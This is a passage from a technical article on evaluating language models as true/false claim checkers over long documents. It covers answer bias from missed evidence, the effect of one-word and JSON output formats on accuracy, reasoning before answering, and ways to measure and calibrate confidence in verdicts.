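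Dilmegani attributes the gap between 90 and 94 percent to the fact that confirming a figure requires finding it, while rejecting one only requires noticing a mismatch. With 50 claims of each kind, the gap is only two claims and could easily be chance. The argument also isn't quite right, because the model has to find the real figure to see that the claimed one doesn't match. Rejecting is easier only if the model answers "no" whenever it finds nothing.

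### When missed evidence looks like falsity

That rule is simple enough to work out. Suppose that a claim depends on k facts in different parts of the document, and that the model finds each one with probability r, independently of the others. It answers True only if it has found all k. It then accepts a true claim with probability

P(True, if the claim is true) = r^k.

| Chance of finding each fact (r) | 1 fact | 2 facts | 4 facts | 8 facts |
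|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |

A longer document lowers r, and the exponent magnifies the effect. If r drops from 0.95 to 0.80, a model's accuracy falls by 15 points on true claims that depend on one fact and by 40 points on true claims that depend on four. The model still rejects every false claim, because it never finds support for the false detail. All its errors are therefore true claims that it called False. These answers look to a user like evidence against the claim, but they only mean that the model missed something in the document.

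If half the claims are true, overall accuracy is (1 + r^k) / 2. In FLenQA, k is 2, and accuracy fell from 0.92 at the shortest length to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens, so the formula gives an r of 0.92 at the shortest length and 0.60 at 3,000 tokens. These estimates overstate how often the models missed a fact, since some of them gave no answer and accuracy fell even when the text repeated both facts throughout.

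The formula's assumption that a model finds each fact independently is also too strict for most documents. A model that finds one fact will usually find another in the same paragraph, so the two count almost as one. The formula fits facts in distant chapters better.

One NoCha error follows the rule closely. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected a true claim about the novel *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, that Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child and disappeared in 1966, because the text "never explicitly stated" who the father was. Chapters set in 1966 leave open whether the father was John or another man, but late in the book, in the present day, John settles the question by telling the heroine that he is her grandfather. The model had the evidence from the 1966 chapters but missed John's later statement.

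Stronger support comes from a version of the NoCha test in which Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the excerpts that a keyword search ranked as most relevant. With five excerpts, about 1,400 words in total, much of the evidence must have been missing. GPT-4o accepted 34 percent of the true claims and rejected 90 percent of the false ones. With 50 excerpts, it accepted 66 percent of the true claims and rejected 80 percent of the false ones. The lean towards False was strongest with the shortest prompt, so missing evidence can cause it even when the prompt is short.

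### Models that accept what they cannot refute

Claude 3 Opus leaned towards True on whole books, and so came closer to a rule of answering False only when the model has found a contradiction. A model following this rule accepts every true claim and rejects a false one only if it finds a passage that conflicts with it. One such passage is enough, however many parts of the claim are true.

Neither rule fits any of these models exactly. The first predicts that a model rejects all false claims, and the second that it accepts all true ones. A mixture of the two does better. Let a be the share of claims that the model settles correctly from the text, and assume that this share is the same for true and false claims. For the rest, it answers True with probability g, whatever the claim. If t is its accuracy on true claims and f its accuracy on false claims, then

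t = a + (1 − a) × g,

f = a + (1 − a) × (1 − g).

Adding the two equations gives a = t + f − 1, so g = (1 − f) / (2 − t − f). When there are equal numbers of true and false claims, g is the share of the model's errors that come from accepting a false claim. The model rejects every claim it can't settle when g = 0 and accepts every such claim when g = 1.

| Model and input on NoCha | True claims right | False claims right | Settled from the text (a) | Unsettled claims called True (g) |
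|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | 34% | 90% | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, 25 excerpts | 58% | 82% | 39% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, 50 excerpts | 66% | 80% | 45% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, whole book | 77% | 76% | 53% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole book | 55% | 83% | 39% | 27% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 57% | 79% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 82% | 65% | 47% | 66% |

The last two columns are estimates from a crude model, which assumes that GPT-4o never misreads the right passage once it finds it. By these estimates, GPT-4o settled more claims as it received more of the book, but it also became much more likely to accept the claims it couldn't settle. This may be because a whole novel contains the right characters, places and events for nearly any claim about it, whereas a few excerpts may contain nothing that resembles a false claim. GPT-4o may mistake the general resemblance for support.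 The comparison is imperfect because the excerpts came with a different prompt and covered some books that were too long for GPT-4o to read whole.

Roig's results also suggest that long texts do not simply make models more sceptical. Some of the questions asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was invented. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate of invented answers rose for 19 of the 26 models. For GLM 4.6, it rose from 7 percent at 32,000 tokens to 72 percent at 200,000. Greater scepticism should have lowered these rates. The rise may not fully apply to True/False verdicts, because an open question invites an answer in a way that a True/False claim does not.

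The claim-only runs by Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that models differ in which verdict they favor when they have no evidence. On FEVEROUS, Llama 3.1 70B accepted only 34 percent of the supported claims and rejected 91 percent of the refuted ones. On HOVER, Qwen2.5 7B accepted 75 percent of the supported claims and rejected 38 percent of the refuted ones. If these models missed the evidence in a long document, Llama would tend to reject true claims and Qwen would tend to accept false ones.

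A user can measure this default for a particular model and type of document by taking true claims whose evidence is in a known chapter, deleting that chapter, and counting how often the model still answers True. The claims should be about something the model can't know from its training, or memory will inflate the count. If the model mostly answers False without the chapter, its False verdicts on long documents need a second look, and likewise for True.

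## One-word answers and reasoning

Levy and colleagues found that replies giving the answer before the reasoning were more often wrong, but they could not tell from their data whether the order caused the errors. Experiments that change only the form of the reply can test this better. Most of them use short math and logic problems, and their results differ on how much a required format harms accuracy, partly because "format" can mean several different constraints.

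### Four constraints on the reply

| Constraint | Example | How it could cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | "Reply with one word." | The model can't write out intermediate steps. |
| Order | "Give your verdict, then explain it." | The explanation comes too late to affect the verdict. |
| Syntax | "Reply in JSON." | The model has to produce correct markup while it reasons. |
| Constrained decoding | The software blocks every token except "True" and "False". | The model can't begin the reply it would otherwise have written. |

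A JSON schema with a single Boolean field imposes a short answer, JSON syntax and constrained decoding all at once. If accuracy drops after a developer introduces such a schema, the developer can't tell from the drop alone which of the three is responsible.

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing a paragraph of reasoning before answering adds computation and lets the model build on what it has already written. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) cites a proof that a model restricted to a finite set of output forms, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in the class TC0, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can compute. Working out who holds a key after fifty handovers may fall outside that class, but checking whether one sentence about the key appears in the book is almost certainly within it.

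Asking for the verdict first and the explanation second should affect accuracy in much the same way as asking for the verdict alone.

### Masking with a two-word vocabulary

Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest. If m(v) is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability of token v is

p′(v) = p(v) × m(v) / Σ p(w) × m(w), with the sum running over every token w.

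When only "True" and "False" are allowed, this becomes

p′(True) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)).

If a model gives "True" a probability of 70.5 percent, "False" 25.9 percent and "The" 3.5 percent, masking every word except "True" and "False" raises those two to 73 and 27 percent. The ratio between them stays the same, so greedy decoding gives the same verdict.

Suppose the model was about to explain its answer, with 98 percent probability on "The", 0.8 percent on "True" and 1.2 percent on "False" as the first word. Masking every word except "True" and "False" gives them 40 and 60 percent, so the verdict is False. If the explanation beginning with "The" would have ended in True nine times out of ten, the model would have answered True about 89 percent of the time without the mask. The mask changed the verdict by removing the explanation, so the underlying cause is the restriction to a one-word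 answer.

Restricting the spelling of the answer can change the result. In an invented example, a model gives "TRUE" 50 percent, "FALSE" 20 percent, "true" 8 percent and "false" 12 percent. Counting both spellings, True leads by 58 to 32. A JSON Boolean allows only the lower-case words, so False leads by 60 to 40. In practice, both spellings probably favor the same answer most of the time, but using the same spelling in the prompt and the schema is an easy precaution.

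In longer replies, masking can also lead the model into a reply that is valid but poor, because it checks only whether the next token is allowed. Researchers have developed decoding methods to correct this, but the problem doesn't arise with a one-word verdict, which has no later tokens.

### The first evidence of harm

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with structured replies on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, using five models and nine variants of each prompt. Some prompts only asked for JSON with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Others also used JSON mode, a provider setting that forces the reply to be valid JSON. The table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores on four of the tasks.

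| Task | Free text | JSON on request | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | 57% | 25% | 2% |
| School mathematics | 77% | 49% | 30% |
| Choose one of 49 diagnoses | 44% | 56% | 52% |
| Judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 67% | 80% | 77% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2 percent on the letters task in JSON mode mainly because every reply gave the answer before the reason, so the model answered without reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku's score on school mathematics fell from 87 to 23 percent when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Much of that drop probably came from malformed JSON rather than bad arithmetic, since about 60 percent of its JSON replies on that task contained errors that stopped a program from reading them.

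The sports task is the closest to a True/False verdict, although it has no document to read. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain on this task is unreliable because its free-text score varied enormously with the wording of the prompt. For the other four models, requesting JSON changed the score by −3 to +4 points. The largest gain in the study was on the diagnosis task, where Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 42 percent in free text to 85 percent in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevented mistakes in selecting one. A True/False verdict leaves less room for such mistakes because it has only two options.

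### Prompt, markup or decoder

Will Kurt, a critic of that study, reran its datasets with prompts that were more similar across formats and found that structured output improved the results. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe this dispute and try to settle it with tighter controls. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks and compared plain text with JSON, XML and YAML. Every format included a place for reasoning as well as the answer, so the experiment tests the effect of syntax rather than brevity.

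One study reports no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which are 24 combinations of task and format, each counted at two thresholds of statistical significance. The format had a significant effect in 2 of the 24 combinations at the stricter threshold and 3 at the looser one, where chance alone would produce about 1 and 2 respectively. On the task closest to claim checking, a factual verification test based on German credit data, GPT-4o scored 69.3 percent in plain text, 70.0 in JSON, 68.9 in XML and 71.3 in YAML. The tests could have missed small effects, since some tasks had only a few hundred items, but a large penalty for JSON syntax seems unlikely for this model. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was even less sensitive to format, while small open models were more sensitive.

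Lee and colleagues found a clearer loss in open-weight models. They tested six open-weight and four closed models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with responses in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Each format again had a section for reasoning before the answer. In one condition the prompt only requested the format, and in another constrained decoding also enforced it.

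Across the open-weight models, average accuracy was 61.5 percent in free text, 57.3 percent when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7 percent when the software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7 to 92.2 percent but barely changed accuracy. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect was already present with the prompt alone.

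A prompt that asks for JSON may lower accuracy partly by making replies shorter. About 71 percent of the structured replies were shorter than the same model's free-text reply to the same question. Correct answers became wrong most often when the structured reply was much shorter or much longer than the free-text one, with rates above 40 percent at the extremes. This is only an association, since harder questions could cause both the difference in length and the errors. But the results suggest that a model asked for JSON tends to write out less of its reasoning, even when the schema leaves room for it.

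Three of the four closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. But when the software enforced XML on the mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell by 59 points, the worst result in the study, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON did not lower its accuracy. Lee and colleagues think its training in structured output covered JSON but not other formats.

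The effect of constrained decoding also depends on the model's training. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but, on tasks that required generating text, often hurt models trained as assistants.

Few studies vary the syntax of a one-word reply. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) does so with prompts such as "Name a tree", for which many answers are equally good. When models had to reply in a data format instead of prose, their answers moved slightly towards the most common choice. Taken individually, only six of the 44 models showed a clear shift, all in the same direction. True/False claims differ from these prompts because they have a right answer, but a format could plausibly strengthen a model's default verdict in the same way when the model is unsure.

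### The size of the schema

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format does harm when the problem already uses most of the model's capacity. The main test used 100 hard competition mathematics problems and a long JSON schema with fields for the answer, a restatement of the problem, an estimate of its difficulty, possible pitfalls and a check of each step. A control prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose.

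| Model | Free-form reasoning | Same content in prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku 4.5's 36-point drop comes mostly from the length limit. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, and 49 percent of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit, nearly always with a wrong result. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84.0 percent, less than 5 points below free-form reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's replies never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped, so its drop has another cause. Fan's explanation is that writing valid JSON competes with reasoning.

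The result for Sonnet 4.6 is less certain than it looks in the table. In a separate comparison of schemas, Sonnet scored 93 percent with the long schema, but two later reruns of that condition gave 60 and 63 percent, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's systems, which is possible, but a real effect of the format in the changed system would look the same. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, also fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on another set of competition problems, but that difference is only seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance.

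Smaller schemas did much less harm. With a reasoning field followed by an answer field, Haiku scored 90.3 percent and GPT-4o-mini 58.3 percent, about as well as in free-form replies. GPT-4o scored 58.7 percent with the same schema. When the prompt allowed only an answer field, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 17.0 percent, while Haiku still scored 89.7 percent and GPT-4o-mini 53.7 percent. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini most likely kept most of their accuracy because they wrote out their working anyway, as only the prompt restricted the format. Without constrained decoding, some models may not follow an answer-only instruction.

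The lowest score came from forced function calling, where the model can reply only by filling in the inputs of a developer-defined function. GPT-4o-mini got 10 percent of the problems right, against 60 percent in free form. It had some room to write, but its typical reply was 328 tokens long, compared with 752 in free form. When it could choose between calling the function and writing text, it nearly always wrote text and scored 57 percent.

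### From mathematics to verdicts

A drop from 60 to 10 percent would look much smaller in a True/False test. A guess at a mathematics problem is almost always wrong, while a guess at a verdict is right half the time. If a model can settle a share s of the items and guesses at the rest, its accuracy on True/False items is

s + (1 − s) / 2 = (1 + s) / 2.

When s falls from 60 percent to 10 percent, accuracy falls from 80 percent to 55 percent. A 50-point drop in s therefore lowers accuracy by only 25 points, and part of that decrease may look like ordinary answer bias.

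The benefit of reasoning should also depend on the claim. Competition mathematics requires a chain of steps, whereas checking a claim about one sentence in a novel mainly requires finding that sentence. Writing out reasoning doesn't help much if the model has missed the sentence. It could help with claims that combine facts from several chapters, because the model can write those facts down together before it judges the claim. The disadvantage of a one-word reply should therefore grow as the evidence is spread over more of the document.

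### One-word verdicts on whole books

Karpinska and colleagues compared three answer formats before their main NoCha experiment, giving Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o 176 pairs of claims about ten books. One prompt asked only for the verdict, one asked for the verdict and then an explanation, and one asked for the explanation first. Claude 3 Opus got 39.8 percent of the pairs right with all three, though not the same pairs each time. GPT-4o got 49.4 percent with the verdict only, 48.3 percent with the verdict first and 50.0 percent with the explanation first, a difference of three pairs between its best and worst scores.

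The explanations made almost no difference to accuracy, but the test left little room for them to affect it. The prompt limited them to one paragraph, and many replies in effect gave the verdict first, regardless of the prompt's instructions. In the full experiment, the word "true" or "false" appeared in the first sentence of 68.4 percent of Claude 3 Opus's explanations and 55.7 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

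The researchers also ran four open-weight models on the benchmark with both the full prompt and a simplified version without the request for an explanation.

| Model | Prompt | True claims right | False claims right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | Explanation first | 59.3% | 52.8% | 19.6% |
| Command R | Verdict only | 74.4% | 44.3% | 22.5% |
| Command R+ | Explanation first | 58.7% | 49.2% | 17.3% |
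| Command R+ | Verdict only | 34.6% | 75.3% | 13.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | Explanation first | 34.8% | 46.5% | 9.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Verdict only | 69.5% | 32.0% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-10M | Explanation first | 20.2% | 27.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-10M | Verdict only | 77.5% | 18.7% | 7.5% |

Pair accuracy rose for three models and fell for one, always by less than 6 points. Answer bias changed much more. With the simplified prompt, Command R moved towards True (criterion c went from about −0.08 to −0.40), while Command R+, from the same company, moved towards False (from about −0.12 to +0.54). Sensitivity d′ rose slightly, from 0.31 to 0.51 for Command R and from 0.20 to 0.29 for Command R+, which is not enough to show a real improvement.

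For Phi-3-mini and Gemma-10M, the simplified prompt seems mainly to have produced more usable verdicts. With the full prompt, only 62.7 percent of Phi-3-mini's replies and 52.5 percent of Gemma-10M's had properly tagged answers, and both models got well under half of all claims right. With the simplified prompt, each got about half right, which is the rate expected from guessing.

A change of wording that barely affects overall accuracy can therefore reverse which verdict a model favors. Anyone who switches a checker from explained to one-word replies needs to measure its errors again, separately for true and false claims. These are weak models from 2024, all below chance on pairs. A model that can settle more claims from the text relies on its bias for fewer of them.

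### Verifiers trained to reason

The largest reported benefit of reasoning in claim verification comes from a very small model. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 24,100 examples with reasoning, so that it writes a short rationale and then a binary verdict. On a collection of claims paired with source documents, it reached a balanced accuracy of 78.1 percent, compared with 57.5 percent without the reasoning step. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two labels, so a constant answer scores 50 percent.

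MiniCheck 7B, which is seven times as large as the small model, reached that level without reasoning, scoring 77.4 percent on the same collection. On scientific claims, the small model scored 64.7 percent and MiniCheck 50.0 percent, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. This makes the 14.7-point gap a doubtful measure of the value of reasoning, because MiniCheck's threshold may have been wrong for these claims.

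Without the extra training, Gemma was less accurate when prompted to reason step by step than when asked for a direct answer. A small model can easily write a mistaken rationale and then follow it to the wrong verdict. Rao and colleagues found that training the model with a simple reward for correct format and correct verdicts worked less well than training it on examples of reasoning. The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on whether the model has learned to reason about evidence, which may be why asking the NoCha models for one paragraph did so little. Training in reasoning also helped Phi-4 on 3,000-token texts, which is consistent with this.

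### Thinking before a one-word answer

A one-word answer should cost a model less accuracy when thinking comes first. The limit of one word applies only to the visible answer, so the model can find the relevant passages, compare them with the claim and reach a conclusion before the limit takes effect. Constrained decoding then has little left to change. If the thinking ends by concluding that the claim is true, the probabilities for the next token might be 97 percent for "True" and 2 percent for "False", and masking the remaining 1 percent makes almost no difference. (It does matter for how to read those probabilities as confidence, because they now depend on the model's own conclusion.)

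Lee and colleagues found that requiring a format hardly affected the models' thinking. Questions that led to long thinking in free text also did so with a required format, and at most 3 percent of the sentences in the thinking mentioned the format. Turning thinking on significantly improved accuracy in 43 of 72 comparisons and significantly reduced it in 11, most of them logic puzzles. The average gain across all 72 was 9.2 points. In Fan's test of Claude Opus 4.7, thinking narrowed the gap between JSON and free-form answers from 5.3 to 2.3 points, but the sample was too small to establish the difference.

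Reasoning can also make a model worse at following the instruction to reply with one word. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on two instruction-following benchmarks. One benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or no commas. When the prompt told the models to reason step by step first, 13 of 14 met fewer of these requirements. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 86.5 to 79.5 percent.

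Built-in thinking reduced instruction following about as much as prompted reasoning did, though both effects were small in the models that allow a comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met 90.6 percent of the IFEval requirements without reasoning and 90.2 percent with either prompted reasoning or built-in thinking. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 85.2 to 84.3 percent with prompted reasoning. The related reasoning model R1 met 83.3 percent, but V3 and R1 also differ in training.

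The researchers read the cases in which reasoning had changed the outcome and found that it often helped models produce valid JSON or use a required word the right number of times. It hurt when a model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful remark that broke one. In a True/False task, such a remark would produce "False, because the key opens nothing" where the prompt allowed only "False". The verdict is still correct, but a program that checks for a single word may reject it.

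Li and colleagues tested several remedies. Reviewing its own answers raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 87.6 percent, slightly above its score without reasoning. A separate classifier that decided when to use reasoning recovered about two-thirds of Llama 3 8B's loss. For a fixed set of verdicts, a simpler solution is to let the model reason freely and apply constrained decoding only to the visible answer.

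### Reasoning first, formatting second

Models without built-in thinking can get a similar benefit by first answering in ordinary prose and then converting the answer into the required format. When Tam and colleagues tried this in 2024, most models scored almost the same as in free text. Llama 3 8B did slightly worse because it sometimes introduced errors during the conversion.

Lee and colleagues split the task into two requests and didn't mention a format until the second. Compared with a single request, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in only 2. It is therefore a safer remedy than thinking, though its average gain was smaller, at 6.8 points. Several models did better than in free text, possibly because the second request let them state a clear answer when their first reply lacked one.

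Fan tested two separate requests and also a single reply with free reasoning followed by JSON. The table gives accuracy on the hard mathematics problems, and a dash means the model has no result for that form.

| Form of the reply | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 87% | 56% | 60% |
| Reasoning, then a second request for the format | 86% | 51% | 59% |
| Reasoning, then JSON in the same reply | 84% | 59% | 55% |
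| JSON mode without a schema | – | 51% | 51% |
| Long JSON schema | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Forced function calling | – | – | 10% |

To measure how much of the loss the two-phase reply recovers, Fan averaged three runs and calculated

recovery = (reasoning first − long JSON) / (free-form − long JSON).

The two-phase prompt recovered about 80 percent of the loss for Haiku 4.5, (82.0 − 54.3) / (89.0 − 54.3), and 87 percent for GPT-4o-mini, (56.7 − 37.4) / (59.6 − 37.4). It recovered more than 100 percent for GPT-4o, which did better with the two-phase prompt than in free form.

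These percentages probably overstate the benefit of postponing the format, because the JSON in the second phase had only three main fields, far fewer than the long schema used for comparison. A short schema with reasoning before the answer did at least as well in a single step, scoring 90.3 percent with Haiku and 58.3 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Fan ran the two experiments at different times, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a verdict checker whose only fields are an explanation and then a verdict would gain little from a second step.

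If a second request is necessary, it adds a much smaller proportion of tokens for long documents than for short problems. Lee and colleagues estimate that two requests roughly double the number of tokens, because the second repeats most of the first. But when a model checks a claim about a book, only the first request needs the book. The second can contain just the claim, the model's explanation and an instruction to extract the verdict. That is perhaps 400 tokens in all, which adds about 0.3 percent for an average NoCha book. The instruction should ask the model to copy the verdict reached in the explanation, because it would have to judge the claim again without the book.

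## Measuring confidence in a verdict

A model computes a probability to produce its verdict, but the printed True or False carries at most one bit of information. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) measured what a user loses by keeping only the printed verdict. Three open models solved mathematics problems and then judged, with YES or NO, whether each of their own answers was correct. The table shows the AUROC of three scores. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

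| Model | Problems | Printed verdict | Probability of YES | Classifier on internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | School | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | School | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | School | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Competition | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Competition | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Competition | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

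Qwen's printed verdicts on the school problems were little better than guessing, but the probabilities it assigned to them separated right answers from wrong ones well. In five of the six rows, the activations contained even more information about which answers were right. Most users can get the probabilities at best, because reading the activations requires access to the model's internals and thousands of labelled answers. A classifier trained on one set of problems also did worse on the other.

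### Three ways to recover more than one bit

Token confidence comes directly from the probabilities of the next token. Let t be the total probability of every token that spells True, such as "True", " true" (with a space before it) and "TRUE", and let f be the same total for False. Then

P(True) = t / (t + f),

and the confidence in the verdict is the larger of P(True) and 1 − P(True). If "TRUE" has 50 percent, "true" 8, "FALSE" 20 and "false" 12, P(True) is 58 / 90, or 64 percent. Counting only the capitals would give 71 percent. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, uses the same formula in the equivalent form of logits.

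Stated confidence is a number that the model writes next to its verdict, such as "True, 80%". It works with any model that can follow the instruction. But the number is generated text, so it may not match the model's probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that earlier research found these numbers were usually too high and clustered on a few round values.

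The third signal is agreement across repeated answers. A user sends the same request several times with sampling on and counts how often the replies match. If eight replies out of ten are True, agreement is 80 percent, with a standard error of about 13 points. At a temperature of 0, the replies will nearly always match, so their agreement is not evidence of confidence.

With an answer-only prompt and a temperature of 1, agreement among repeated replies is only a noisy estimate of token confidence. It is also expensive, because each request includes the whole document, but it is useful when the provider hides the token probabilities. When the model reasons first, agreement measures something different, because each reply follows its own line of reasoning.

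In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) compared agreement between a model's replies with accuracy for nine reasoning models on mathematics and general questions. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, answers with higher agreement were more often right. They also trained a small predictor on pairs of replies to many questions, so that a new question needed only one reply. But agreement is not the probability of being right, because a model that misses the same page of a novel every time will give the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

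### Missing probabilities and stray tokens

Many providers no longer return token probabilities. Hsiao found that OpenAI's interface gave the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but at most five for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and only in some configurations. Google stopped returning token probabilities with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports that the interface for GPT-6 Astra rejected a request for them.

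A limit of 20 tokens does little harm. When Gulati and Wunder recalculated their scores with only the top 20, every AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. A limit of five is riskier, because spellings of True and openings such as "The" can fill all five places. The formula then has no value for False and gives P(True) as 100 percent. The list still limits how large the error can be, since no missing token can be more probable than the last one shown. If the spellings of True add up to 96 percent and the fifth token has 0.5 percent, three missing spellings of False have at most 1.5 percent between them, so P(True) is at least about 98.5 percent.

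Matching tokens to verdicts by their first letters can also count the wrong tokens. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, 765 tokens begin with some form of "no", including " not" and " November". The mistake hardly mattered in this case, because the wrongly matched tokens had almost no probability after a request for YES or NO.

Probability on tokens that belong to neither verdict is a bigger problem. When a model is about to begin an explanation, the two verdicts may share only about 2 percent of the probability, and the formula computes confidence from that small share. A program should therefore also record t + f and treat a low total as a sign that the model was about to write something other than a verdict.

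*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) sets certainty to its maximum whenever the two most probable tokens stand for the same verdict. This shortcut can overstate certainty. Suppose "True" has a probability of 30 percent, "true" 25, "False" 24 and "FALSE" 21. The top two tokens both mean True, so the rule assigns maximum certainty, although the totals are 55 percent for True and 45 percent for False.

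Even correctly calculated probabilities tend to pile up at the extremes. In Gulati and Wunder's six experiments, between 68 and 96 percent of the scores were within 0.02 of either 0 or 1. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports a similar pile-up on scientific questions, where the scores had no meaningful relation to correctness. Gulati and Wunder's scores were related to correctness, so the small differences near the extremes must have carried information. Rounding can erase these differences. Scores of 0.991 and 0.9999 become 0.99 and 1.00 when rounded to two decimals, although the original odds are 110 to 1 and 9,999 to 1. Storing the log-odds instead preserves the difference.

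### Calibration, squared error and ranking

A model is calibrated if 70 percent of the verdicts it gives with 70 percent confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual measures of calibration, which need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. None of the nine recent model reports it reviews, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, contain calibration results.

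An invented set of 100 verdicts shows how the measures differ.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Expected calibration error sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

0.80 × 0.14 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.132.

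On average, then, the confidence is about 13 points away from the accuracy, and here it is too high in both bins.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For these verdicts it is

(68 × 0.01² + 12 × 0.99² + 12 × 0.30² + 8 × 0.70²) / 100 = 0.168.

About 70 percent of the model's Brier score comes from the 12 wrong verdicts at 0.99 confidence. If the model had given the same verdicts with a confidence of 0.80 in every one, its Brier score would have been 0.160, which is better because lower scores are better.

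AUROC depends only on how the verdicts rank by confidence. Pairing each of the 80 right verdicts with each of the 20 wrong ones gives 1,600 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 544 pairs, and the two tie in 912. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (544 + 456) / 1,600 = 0.625. The confidence values are too high, but they contain some information about which verdicts are wrong.

If a model gets 80% of the verdicts on a test right and gives every verdict a confidence of 0.80, its calibration error is 0. But its AUROC is 0.5, and because the scores are all the same, they don't help in choosing which verdicts to check. Studies should therefore never report calibration error alone.

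Overconfidence of this kind is easy to correct with labelled examples. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same number. Dividing by 2.65 turns 0.99 into 0.85 and 0.70 into 0.58, which reduces the calibration error from 0.132 to 0.004. A fair test would choose the divisor on one set of claims and measure the error on another. The AUROC stays at 0.625 because scaling doesn't change the order of the confidences. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a related method, Platt scaling, cut the calibration error of Mistral 7B on trivia questions from 0.044 to 0.010 and left the AUROC at 0.621.

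The choice of bins can distort the result. Confidence in a two-way verdict is never below 0.5, so five of ten equal-width bins from 0 to 1 are empty, and most verdicts may fall into the last one. Some researchers instead use bins with equal numbers of verdicts. Bins with few verdicts also show error by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 verdicts at 0.80 confidence, their measured accuracy will differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points on average.

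### Ranking claims and ranking errors

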